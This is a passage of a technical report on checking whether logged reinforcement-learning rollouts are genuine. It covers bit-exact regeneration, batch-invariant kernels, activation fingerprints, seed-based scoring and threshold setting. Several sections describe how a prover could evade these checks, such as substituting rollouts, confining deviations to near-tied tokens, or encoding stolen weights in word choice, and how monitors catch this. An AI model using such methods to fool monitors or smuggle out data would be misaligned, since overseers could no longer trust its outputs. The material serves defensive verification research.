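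A model often reaches the same answer in different words. When Xin and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,319 school mathematics problems under three different loads, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33. In GRPO, however, one changed reward alters the advantages of the whole group, and even an unchanged reward would apply to different tokens. A verifier whose regenerated batch differs slightly from the original will therefore compute a different weight update.

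Small failure rates also make mismatches hard to interpret. If 17 of the 1,024 rollouts in an update diverge, rounding may have caused the mismatches, or the prover may have replaced 17 rollouts. Regeneration can distinguish the two only if an honest prover's rollouts match every time.

### Recording the conditions

One way to reproduce rollouts bit for bit is to run the engine normally and record everything that affects its rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this with unmodified copies of the inference engine vLLM and the Transformers library, using Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in number formats from 16 bits down to 4. Cankaya held fixed the GPU type, the software versions, the number format and its kernels, and the number of GPUs sharing each layer. Repeated runs with the same inputs and batch size then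 gave identical bits, with a few exceptions among models stored as low-precision integers.

He traced the exceptions to kernels that convert these integers back into floating-point numbers. With one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in GPTQ format, results repeated when vLLM used its Marlin kernel. When he turned Marlin off, vLLM fell back on the exllama kernel, which uses atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged.

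The replay needs the same GPU design as the original run, but not the same individual card. Cankaya ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ten times on each of seven GPU products, and the ten runs matched on every product. Results also matched between two versions of the A100, and across two versions of the H100 and the H200. They differed between the A100, H100, A40 and L40S. Updating Nvidia's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

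For later recomputation, the prover has to record:

1. the type of GPU
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the engine used
3. how the prover divided the model among GPUs, separately for prefill and decoding
4. the software versions and any custom kernels
5. the batch size at every forward pass

If the engine mixes prefill and decoding in one pass, the record must also include the status and length of each request in that pass. The list covers only what is needed to reproduce the arithmetic, so for a rollout the prover must add the prompt, the seed and the sampling settings.

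Only the batch record grows with the run, but it stays small. If the engines in the running example decode 64 rollouts at a time, an update takes about 262,000 decoding steps. Storing a four-byte batch size for each step takes about 1 megabyte, compared with 134 megabytes for the token IDs and log-probabilities.

*ScaleRLT* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on models that reuse the same layers several times, shows why the batch record matters. The researchers recomputed log-probabilities for rollouts generated in batches of up to eight. All 167 test configurations matched bit for bit when they followed the original batch schedule, including 36 in which the batch shrank as answers finished. When they recomputed each rollout alone, none of the configurations that had originally used a batch of two or more matched.

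A verifier who relies on such a record has to run batches of the original shape, even to check a single rollout. In Cankaya's tests, the result depended on how many other rollouts were in the batch but never on their text, so the verifier could fill the other places with arbitrary tokens. Xin and colleagues point out that some engines using 8-bit numbers are an exception, because they compute one scaling factor across the whole batch, so the other rollouts' values also affect the result. The verifier would then have to regenerate the whole batch, which at least checks all its rollouts at once.

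Cankaya also built an emulator that predicts a GPU's roundings on an ordinary processor, for verifiers who do not have the prover's hardware. It reproduces the order of additions inside each chip and Nvidia's approximations of functions such as the exponential, for which it stores a 4-gigabyte table of results for every 32-bit input. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the emulator matched every value compared on four types of GPU when they used Nvidia's open CUTLASS kernels. It also matched the standard closed-source library, except for one step on the H100 with a 100-token input, where 38 percent of values differed because the library had switched to a kernel Cankaya had not modelled.

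The emulator covers only the forward pass of dense models on Nvidia hardware. Its published tests feed in whole sequences, whereas a rollout comes from decoding, which can use different kernels. Cankaya estimates that emulation takes at least ten times the basic arithmetic. On his assumptions about processor speed, checking one update of the running example would take about 25 high-end server processors a full day.

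### Removing the dependence on the batch

The alternative is to make the engine batch-invariant, so that a verifier can regenerate one rollout alone and get the original bits. Thinking Machines Lab did this by fixing the order of additions for each request. Its engine uses one kernel configuration for matrix multiplication at every batch size. Its attention kernel, which combines information from all earlier tokens, splits those tokens into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. Another kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and two pieces of 500 the next, but the batch-invariant kernel always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

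Deterministic generation is slower, and later papers quote very different figures for the slowdown. Cankaya gives a throughput loss of about 20 percent for the Thinking Machines kernels, but that figure covers only matrix multiplication. Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes the 42-second result as a throughput penalty of about 61.5 percent, but that is the increase in time, and throughput fell by 38 percent. *QaRL* (2026), which proposes a way to train despite small numerical differences, cites an average twofold slowdown, close to the result for the first version.

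DeepSeek reports much lower overhead for its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its engineers wrote two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order. One uses a single group of cores for each sequence, and the other spreads a sequence over several groups when some would otherwise be idle. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the overhead "negligible" for decoding and "minimal" for the whole set of kernels, but it gives no overall figure.

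Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs change with the batch because the engine switches between kernels. Their system, Detent, analyses the code that chooses a kernel, finds the few values through which the batch affects that choice, and fixes them before the engine starts. They generated 512 rollouts at temperature 1 with each of three models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s, and every rollout repeated bit for bit in different batches. The guarantee holds only while the model, hardware setup and fixed values stay the same.

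| What the researchers compared | Cost of determinism |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: matrix multiplication alone | about 20% slower |
| Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 short answers, improved version | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Gond and colleagues: SGLang's deterministic mode, bulk generation | 24–36% less throughput |
| Xin and colleagues: SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded rollouts | about 20–35% less throughput |
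| Xin and colleagues: Detent, seeded rollouts | 8–16% less throughput |

The bulk-generation results are the most relevant to reinforcement learning, because a training run needs many rollouts quickly and no user is waiting for each response. Results for interactive use can be far worse. In Xin and colleagues' serving tests, vLLM's batch-invariant mode took up to ten times as long per token as its normal mode, partly because requests queued up.

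LLM-42, Gond and colleagues' own system, generates tokens with the unmodified fast kernels, then recomputes those tokens in blocks of fixed shape and discards everything after the first mismatch. An operator can request this for only some answers, which saves a lot of recomputation in ordinary use. It would save little in an audited training run, where the prover has to keep every rollout reproducible because the verifier chooses its sample afterwards.

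In the running example, a verifier might regenerate ten of the 1,000 updates, but Detent would add 9 to 19 percent to the prover's generation time, as much as generating another 90 to 190 updates. If verification were the only purpose, recording batch sizes would add much less overhead. It could also help the verifier detect undeclared work. Cankaya notes that a prover could hide such work by slipping additional requests into a batch. With ordinary kernels, those requests can change the rounding of the declared ones, a trace that batch-invariant kernels remove.

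### When the trainer and the engine disagree

Developers also want exact arithmetic because the trainer and the inference engine can assign different probabilities to the same tokens. The two programs use different kernels, and the trainer processes each rollout in one pass while the engine decodes it token by token. In one test by Xin and colleagues, a standard trainer reproduced the exact log-probabilities of only 1 to 48 percent of the sampled tokens, depending on the step.

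Most of the gaps are tiny, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found occasional tokens whose log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, so one program assigned them almost 2.7 times the probability that the other did. In one example the engine wrote "The problem states that", while the trainer's most probable next token was a colon and a line break.

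This biases training because the update formula assumes that the rollouts came from the policy whose probabilities the trainer is adjusting. A trainer that recomputes the old probabilities itself, as Yang and colleagues' does, leaves the engine's probabilities out of the correction ratio. Using them fixes the ratio, but the trainer still calculates the gradient with its own arithmetic, so an update that makes a good token more likely in the trainer can make it less likely in the engine. In the first ten steps of one run, the probabilities of 17.3 percent of tokens moved in the wrong direction, compared with none when the trainer and engine matched exactly.

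To isolate the effect, the researchers built an engine called VeXact that matches the trainer bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM on otherwise identical runs. With vLLM, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter model rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With VeXact, it reached 0.753. In longer GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM's rollouts, it eventually declined under both methods of obtaining the old probabilities.

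Correcting for the mismatch can also stabilize training. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, training collapsed when the mismatch was left uncorrected, but ran smoothly with a correction or when the two programs agreed exactly. The VeXact researchers likewise found that training with a combination of existing corrections closely followed their exact run. A developer who cares only about stable training can therefore use a correction and keep the faster kernels.

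The developers of vLLM showed in *Bitwise-exact Batch Invariant On-Policy Reinforcement Learning with vLLM and TorchTitan* (November 2025) that vLLM and the training library TorchTitan can be made to agree bit for bit, although they were developed separately. They checked every kernel call in both programs, reused vLLM's batch-invariant kernels for the trainer's forward pass, and wrote simple backward passes for them. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. Over 100 steps, the matched version learned faster and reached a higher reward than the version with different kernels. The two programs took turns on a single machine, which the developers say is uncommon in large runs. They report no figure for the slowdown.

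Such a match could make exact regeneration much faster for a verifier. Decoding is slow because each token depends on the one before. A verifier with the log can instead feed the whole rollout through the model in one pass to get the probabilities at every position, then check that the recorded random numbers select the logged tokens. If the first token is right, the second was drawn from the right context, and so on to the end. This check is therefore equivalent to decoding the rollout again, as long as the kernels give identical bits in both cases.

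At two operations per parameter per token, this would take about 2.3 processor-hours for each update of the running example, a third of the time needed to replay the weight update. Gond and colleagues report that processing known tokens in parallel is typically 10 to 100 times as efficient as decoding. Scoring the finished text must give the same log-probabilities as generating it, and Xin and colleagues confirmed that it did for their 512 rollouts per model.

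A "zero mismatch" result does not always show that a rollout can be regenerated bit for bit. The exact mode in *Miles v0.1* guarantees only that the two programs compute the same log-probability for each sampled token. It does not guarantee that they compute the same probabilities for the alternatives, which also affect the draw. Its engine also scores the finished rollout in a separate pass instead of reporting the log-probabilities it used while decoding. A difference of zero therefore shows that two scoring passes match, and a verifier would still need evidence that decoding used the same probabilities.

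### Repeating a whole run

Regenerating a rollout from a saved policy version is easier than repeating a whole run from its starting weights, because in a whole run any difference in one update carries over into the next round of rollouts. verl, an open-source reinforcement learning program, has a mode for this. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the mode's five layers.

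The lowest layer seeds every random-number generator in PyTorch, the numerical library, and sets it to use deterministic kernels. Where no such kernel exists, PyTorch prints a warning and continues, so a verifier should read the warnings before relying on the result. The next layer passes the same settings to every process before it starts, because Python otherwise randomizes some of its hashes at startup, which can change the order in which a program handles its data.

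A third layer switches on vLLM's batch-invariant mode and gives each request a seed equal to a configured number plus the index of the engine copy that handles it. Taken literally, this formula gives every request on the same copy the same seed, so two attempts at the same problem would be identical. A GRPO run needs a formula that also varies with the attempt. Fixing the formula before training would also stop the prover from trying many seeds and keeping the rollouts it likes.

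The fourth layer makes scheduling repeatable. The order in which requests arrive and the choice of engine copy normally depend on small timing differences, so verl gives each request a unique priority and uses a fixed rule to break ties between copies. The last layer makes any reward model (a neural network that grades rollouts) process one request at a time.

The mode typically reduces training throughput by 10 to 30 percent when no reward model is used. The supplied end-to-end test trains a half-billion-parameter model twice in the same way, for five steps on two GPUs, and compares the reward curves bit for bit. For replay verification, comparing hashes of the weights would be a more direct test. Hu and colleagues recommend the mode for debugging, regression testing and research, and advise users to leave it off in production. The mode works only when the model answers in a single turn,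 because tools take varying amounts of time to return results.

### At production scale

Ordinary engines repeat their results when run again under the recorded conditions, and batch-invariant engines do so without a record of the batch. Nondeterminism therefore does not rule out regeneration in general. The evidence from Xin and colleagues' rollout tests covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has built the necessary kernels for a model more than 20 times that size.

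Production runs are harder mainly because they combine many features that researchers have tested separately or not at all. For example, when RadixArk trained a 744-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks, the engines served an 8-bit copy of the model while the trainer kept 16-bit weights, so the two could not be expected to agree bit for bit. A small draft model proposed several tokens at a time for the main model to check, so a verifier would need the draft model's weights and the exact rule for accepting its proposals. The run was also asynchronous. Miles's exact mode starts only for two small dense models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

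Asynchronous training does not by itself prevent regeneration. A verifier can switch weights wherever the log's version labels change, as long as the log also records whether the engine recomputed its stored intermediate results for the earlier tokens. But asynchronous training gives the developer less reason of its own to use exact kernels. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rollouts from older weights still differ from the current policy even when the trainer and the engine use identical arithmetic. The developer therefore needs a correction for old data, and the same correction can often compensate for rounding differences.

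DeepSeek has kernels that can regenerate rollouts exactly, but it still logs every token as it is generated, with the immediate purpose of recovering from interruptions. Restarting an interrupted rollout from scratch with new random numbers would favour short answers, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that reusing the original seed on a deterministic engine would remove this bias, but the engine would have to decode the lost tokens again, which takes far more compute than reading them from a log.

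## Checking logged rollouts when exact regeneration is not possible

A verifier often cannot regenerate rollouts bit for bit. The prover may have used ordinary kernels without recording its batch sizes, or the verifier may have a different type of GPU. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) expect approximate checks to remain necessary because real deployments mix GPU types, custom kernels and inference engines. A scoring check suits these conditions because the verifier compares numbers within a tolerance and does not have to reproduce the text.

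### How a scoring check works

The verifier takes a rollout from the log and goes through five steps:

1. It loads the policy version that the log names and checks the weights against the commitment.
2. It feeds the whole rollout through the model in a single pass, with the prompt and any tool output as context.
3. At each position where the model wrote a token, it reads the probabilities that its own copy gives to the possible next tokens. Some methods also use activations, the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to those probabilities.
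4. It compares these numbers with the ones the prover logged, or with the logged token itself.
5. It combines the differences into a score and accepts the rollout if the score is within a tolerance fixed beforehand.

A scoring check always continues from the logged text, so a changed token does not affect later positions the way it does in regeneration. If rounding makes the verifier's copy of the model select a different token at position 500, the verifier records one mismatch and still uses the logged token as context for position 501. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, 81 percent of regenerated rollouts in the running example would diverge, but a scoring check would find only one or two mismatches in a typical rollout.

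A verifier needs a separate pass for each policy version that a rollout spans. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a rollout could span two consecutive versions, and the engines recomputed their stored results for the earlier text whenever new weights arrived. A verifier would score the first part with the old weights, then run the whole text through the new weights and score only the second part. If the engines had instead kept the old results, the verifier would also have to use them when scoring the second part. Otherwise, even correctly generated tokens would show differences that rounding could not explain.

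Scoring a text takes about as much arithmetic as generating it, but much less time. To generate each token, the processors have to read all the model's weights from memory, and they cannot start on the next token until the current one is known. Generating one rollout in the running example would mean reading 200 gigabytes 16,384 times in succession, which would take at least 2.3 minutes on eight processors that each read 3 terabytes per second. When scoring, the tokens are already known, so the processors can read each layer's weights once and apply them to every position together. Arithmetic is then the bottleneck, and the same eight processors would finish in about a second at 400 trillion operations per second each.

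Engines narrow this gap by decoding many rollouts at once, so each read of the weights serves all of them. Karvonen and colleagues put the remaining advantage of parallel scoring at 3 to 5 times. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3 to 10 times. Gond and colleagues report a larger advantage, of 10 to 100 times.

### Fingerprints of the activations

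Comparing activations can detect differences that comparing tokens misses, because two slightly different models often choose the same token but rarely compute the same intermediate values. However, activations take up a lot of space. Even for an 8-billion-parameter model, the last layer's activations take up 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes. At every 32nd token, the engine keeps only the 128 largest activations and encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial. Large activations are more reliable for comparison because rounding affects them less, whereas small ones can cancel to exactly zero in one execution and not in another.

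The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. With 16-bit activations, TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects one if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

Ong and colleagues tested this mainly on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, using 400 prompts and 512 new tokens per prompt. They varied the GPU, the number of GPUs and the attention software between generation and checking.

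| What changed between generation and checking | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only hardware or attention software | at most 28 |
| An added instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

The method raised no false alarms and missed no substitutions. However, Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing some of these same error measurements, so it may do less well on new models or hardware. They also note that 8-bit inference is harder to distinguish from 16-bit inference, because the margin between them was small, and that slight fine-tuning of the weights is much harder to detect than a change of model.

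The difficulty of detecting slight fine-tuning matters for reinforcement learning because each policy version is a slightly fine-tuned copy of the one before. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which more than 99.4 percent of the weights, once rounded to 16 bits for computation, stayed the same from one step to the next. A verifier could probably tell version 400 from the starting model but might not be able to tell it from version 399. If it could not, it could not confirm that the prover respected a limit on stale data.

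*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used TOPLOC in a real reinforcement learning run. The run trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming problems, with rollouts from outside contributors' computers. The organisers controlled the trainer and the validators, so they acted as the verifier, and each contributor was a prover. Each round used 4,096 rollouts of at most 32,000 tokens, with 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems. Generation took about 4.5 times as much computation as training.

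Checking added little time. Computing the fingerprints slowed the contributors' machines by about 1 percent. Validators checked a random selection of the submitted files and typically finished within a minute. By comparison, in the run with shorter answers, the first file arrived about ten minutes after the new weights had gone out. The system penalised and expelled any contributor whose file failed.

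Ong and colleagues acknowledge that fingerprints alone would not have stopped a contributor from generating answers with a small model and then running them through the large one to compute valid fingerprints. The *INTELLECT-2* validators therefore also checked the probabilities that the large model gave to the submitted tokens. Text from a smaller model tends to contain an extra cluster of tokens that the large model gives a probability near zero.

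Another rule stopped contributors from saving effort by cutting answers short. A rollout had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token whose probability exceeded 0.1. Honest contributors will sometimes sample a stop token with a lower probability, so the rule must reject some of their rollouts.

Karvonen and colleagues describe fingerprints as evidence only of "reconstructability". Anyone who has the weights can write any text, run it through the model and record activations that match it perfectly. Logged log-probabilities have the same weakness. The weakness is less serious when the prover is a contributor trying to save computing power, because running the large model uses up much of what they would save. A developer who wants to insert chosen text into its own training run already has the large model and needs only one extra pass.

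Other systems use a similar approach. *VeriLLM* (2025) compares internal states across different devices, with a verification overhead of about 1 percent. In Templar Research's *grail-v0*, much as in *INTELLECT-2*, outside participants generate rollouts, validators check them, and a central trainer uses the ones that pass.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a method that spares the verifier even one full pass through the model. The prover commits to every activation, and the verifier picks a random path from an output back to the input and recomputes only the values along it. The prover can produce the evidence in milliseconds, while full cryptographic proofs take minutes. They tested the method on image classifiers and on Llama-2-7B. Their security argument applies only when the prover substitutes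 a model that behaves very differently from the declared one, so it would not cover the substitution of a neighbouring policy version.

### Using the sampling seed

If the prover also commits to its random seeds, the verifier can work out which token the engine should have drawn. Many engines, including vLLM, draw tokens with a procedure called Gumbel-Max sampling. The model gives each candidate token a score, called a logit. To each logit the engine adds a random number, fixed by the seed and multiplied by the temperature, and it picks the candidate with the highest total. Here is an example with three candidates at temperature 1:

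| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 2.0 | 55% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "then" | 1.5 | 33% | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| "but" | 0.5 | 12% | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Suppose the engine should have picked "then", but the log contains "so". A verifier without the seed would see nothing wrong, because "so" was the most likely token. With the seed, the verifier finds that "so" scored 0.3 lower than "then". This mismatch is suspicious because rounding usually shifts logits by much less than that. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.001.

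Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses this gap as its score. The gap is zero when the logged token is the one the verifier expects. The verifier caps very large gaps so that a few outliers do not dominate the score. It then averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted runs. The prover does no extra work during generation and logs only the seed besides the tokens.

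The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, compressing only the KV cache (the model's stored intermediate results for earlier tokens) to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

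One test used the correct model with the wrong seed. The text was a plausible sample, so a check based on likelihood alone should have accepted it. Token-DiFR detected the wrong seed after about 100 to 500 tokens. Replaying with the seed therefore ties a rollout to a particular execution much more closely than checking whether the text was likely.

Likelihood checks are also easier to evade. A verifier without the seed can compute the average log-probability of the logged tokens and compare it with the average for honest text. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average matched the honest one. This reduced the check's detection rate to nearly chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

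As in regeneration, the prover has to commit to the seed, or to a rule that generates it, before the rollout exists, so that it cannot choose among seeds. The verifier also needs the exact sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues propose, but did not test, an algorithm for speculative decoding, which uses a draft model, as RadixArk's large training run did.

Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which compresses activations with a random projection so that a verifier can check the forward pass using very few tokens. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it does not check the sampling, so they recommend combining it with Token-DiFR when the verifier needs high confidence.

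Rinberg and colleagues developed the same seed-based scores to stop a hacked server from secretly sending out a model's weights. The server could encode the weights in its choice of words while each answer still looked normal. In their design, a separate trusted server replays a random sample of logged answers. For each logged token, it estimates the probability that the engine would draw that token from the given seed, allowing for rounding noise, and flags the token if the probability is too low.

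This approach can measure how much freedom the verifier's tolerance leaves the server. If the verifier would accept any of n tokens at some position, the server can convey at most log₂ n bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. The sum over all positions is an upper limit for the whole text, whatever encoding the server uses.

Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector reduced the information a server could smuggle out to less than 0.5 percent, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. They give the false-positive rate as below 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the body.

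### Where to set the threshold

Every tolerance leads to two kinds of error: false alarms, where the verifier rejects an honest rollout, and missed substitutions, where it accepts a false one. Lowering the tolerance reduces missed substitutions but increases false alarms.

If a verifier separately tests each of the 10,240 rollouts from ten updates, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 100 false accusations. To keep the chance of any false accusation below about 1 percent, each test would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

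Testing single tokens is even worse. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1 percent of correctly sampled tokens in one model received the maximum suspicion score. At that rate, an honest rollout in the running example would contain about 16 such tokens. They therefore combine the score with the token's rank among the model's candidates, and let each operator decide how to pool the evidence.

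Pooling also makes it harder to detect a few replaced rollouts. If the prover replaces 10 of the 1,024 rollouts in an update, the average over the whole update will barely move. Long rollouts reduce this problem because the verifier can test each one separately. Karvonen and colleagues consider 5,000 to 10,000 tokens enough for most purposes, and a rollout in the running example has 16,384. But they reached those totals by combining short answers, and rounding errors may behave differently late in a long text. Ong and colleagues found that errors grew moderately over the first 2,048 tokens.

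An edited passage in an otherwise genuine rollout can also go undetected if the verifier checks only the average. A second score that gives more weight to rare, large gaps can help find it. Karvonen and colleagues found that a higher cap on gaps worked better for catching rare sampling faults and a lower cap for detecting compression. They recommend running several such detectors in parallel.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest replays disagree with the original.

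| Model | Mismatched tokens | Answers with at least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1.65% | 74.8% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 1.75% | 87.2% |

The figures imply average answers of roughly 200 to 450 tokens. At the rate for Qwen3-32B, an honest rollout of 16,384 tokens would have about 90 mismatches, so a mismatch alone would not show that a rollout was dishonest. The gap between the two leading candidates for a token is more informative. Between 10 and 40 percent of tokens mismatched where the candidates were almost tied, but fewer than 0.1 percent did where the gap was widest.

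The two mixture-of-experts models were noisier, possibly because small rounding differences send tokens to different experts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since the four models also differ in other ways.

Their method controls false alarms over an entire period of monitoring. They first use trusted answers to estimate how often an honest answer contains a mismatch with a gap above a certain size. The monitor then starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each new answer by

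1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is an upper estimate of the honest rate, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets before seeing the answer. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8 and its absence multiplies it by 0.8. For honest answers, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. If half of the answers contained such mismatches, it would pass 200 after about 13 answers.

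The full method averages seven of these scores, one for each gap size, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. This keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated attacks. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. They also tested a simple version of Rinberg and colleagues' rule that raised an alarm at the first token in its most suspicious category. It missed all of these attacks because the attacker used only high-ranking tokens, which the rule never places in that category. It also raised an alarm on every honest series, because honest sampling occasionally draws a low-ranking token.

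An attacker who knew the seed could limit its deviations to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The monitor still detected the faster attacks on the two dense models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected none within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. The known-seed case is more relevant to replay verification because a developer auditing its own run would normally know the seeds.

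The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that the model, the prompts and the software stay the same as during calibration. In reinforcement learning the model changes with every update, so a verifier might have to recalibrate for each policy version it audits. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 250 trusted answers for calibration, which is about a quarter of the answers in one update of the running example.

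### More samples do not fix a bad threshold

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) shows how a threshold can look accurate and still miss the substitutions that matter. In the workflow Alimoğlu studied, a language model answers questions with the help of a retriever and a tool. To check an answer, the verifier runs the model again k times and uses text embeddings to measure how far the logged answer is in meaning from each new one. It accepts the answer if the median distance is at most 0.608, the threshold that worked best on calibration data.

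On new questions, this threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs that answered different questions. Alimoğlu then submitted confident but false answers to the right question. The verifier accepted 26 of 29 false answers with one new run and 27 with five. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, yet its distance from the correct answer was only 0.115.

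Honest answers had a median distance of 0.088 and false ones 0.240, both far below the threshold. Additional runs measure the distance more precisely but do not change it, so they help only when the true distance is on the correct side of the threshold.

A scoring check compares token scores instead of meanings, but it can fail in the same way. Suppose that honest rollouts have an average gap of 0.002, rollouts from a slightly altered policy have an average gap of 0.004, and the threshold is 0.010. Scoring ten times as many tokens would only make the verifier more certain that the altered policy's gap is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.003, scoring more tokens would help the verifier distinguish the altered policy from the honest one.

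Thresholds tend to be too high when they have to cover honest runs on many kinds of hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from A100 and H200 processors, the standard score for Qwen3-30B-A3B could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although it could when the verifier used the same setup as the prover. They left runs with the Hugging Face library out of the pool because honest results from that library differed from vLLM's about as much as results from an engine that stored its intermediate values in 8 bits. The parties to an agreement would have to decide which of these differences count as honest.

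Alimoğlu also tried setting a separate threshold for each answer, based on how much the verifier's own new runs differed. With five runs, this caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of the 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest answers caught 9. But with only three runs, the new rule rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers, because three runs give a poor estimate of the normal variation. The rule caught 11 of 15 false answers from an attacker who knew it.

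Ong and colleagues likewise suggest that TOPLOC may need a separate threshold for each text, based on how unstable the verifier's own computation is. For a logged rollout, a verifier could estimate that instability by scoring the same tokens several times with different batch sizes or kernels.

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves the prover some freedom, because the verifier has to accept either token wherever rounding could have decided between them. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of tokens are such branching points, which would be about 330 in a rollout from the running example. Each choice also changes the context for everything that follows, so a prover could choose between quite different continuations while staying within the tolerance. One of Cankaya's central arguments for exact methods is that statistical checks can limit this hidden freedom but cannot remove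 it.

### Costs in the running example

Scoring the tokens of one update takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table compares an audit of ten updates with regeneration, on 80 processors that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second. The regeneration times assume that decoding takes 3 to 10 times as long as scoring, the range given by Rinberg and colleagues. The storage figures exclude the 134-gigabyte log of tokens and log-probabilities.

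| Method | Extra records for the whole run | Operations | Time | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging alone | none | almost none | almost none | nobody changed the log after the commitment |
| Scoring 10 updates with TOPLOC fingerprints | 135 GB | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 17 minutes | the fingerprints fit the declared policy and the logged text |
| Scoring 10 updates with seeds | 8 MB | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 17 minutes | the declared policy would have drawn the logged tokens, apart from near-ties |
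| Regenerating 10 updates exactly | about 1 GB | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 50 minutes to 3 hours | the declared policy and seeds give exactly the logged tokens |
| Regenerating all 1,000 updates exactly | about 1 GB | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 4 to 12 days | the same, for every rollout |

Most of the gigabyte logged for regeneration is batch sizes, which don't need to be logged if the kernels are batch-invariant. Seeds add the least to the log and allow a much stronger check than fingerprints do, so a prover has little reason to leave them out.

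Both scoring and regeneration require the old policy versions, which take up far more space than these records. Full copies of all 1,000 would occupy 200 terabytes. Storing only the changes, as Miles can, would take about 4 terabytes plus one full starting copy. This estimate is based on at most 0.6 percent of the weights changing at each update, as in the 1.5-billion-parameter run, and on seven bytes for each changed weight and its position. The proportion may differ in a 100-billion-parameter model because it depends on the learning rate and the sizes of the weights.

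Scoring also lets the verifier spread its sample across more updates, because it can check a single rollout, whereas update replay needs every rollout in a batch. Suppose the prover substituted all the rollouts in 5 of the 1,000 updates. A verifier that scored ten complete updates would have only about a 5 percent chance of including one of the five. If it instead scored ten random rollouts from every update, it would do slightly less arithmetic and be certain to test some of the substituted rollouts, but it would have to load all 1,000 policy versions.

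## Tools, simulators and live services

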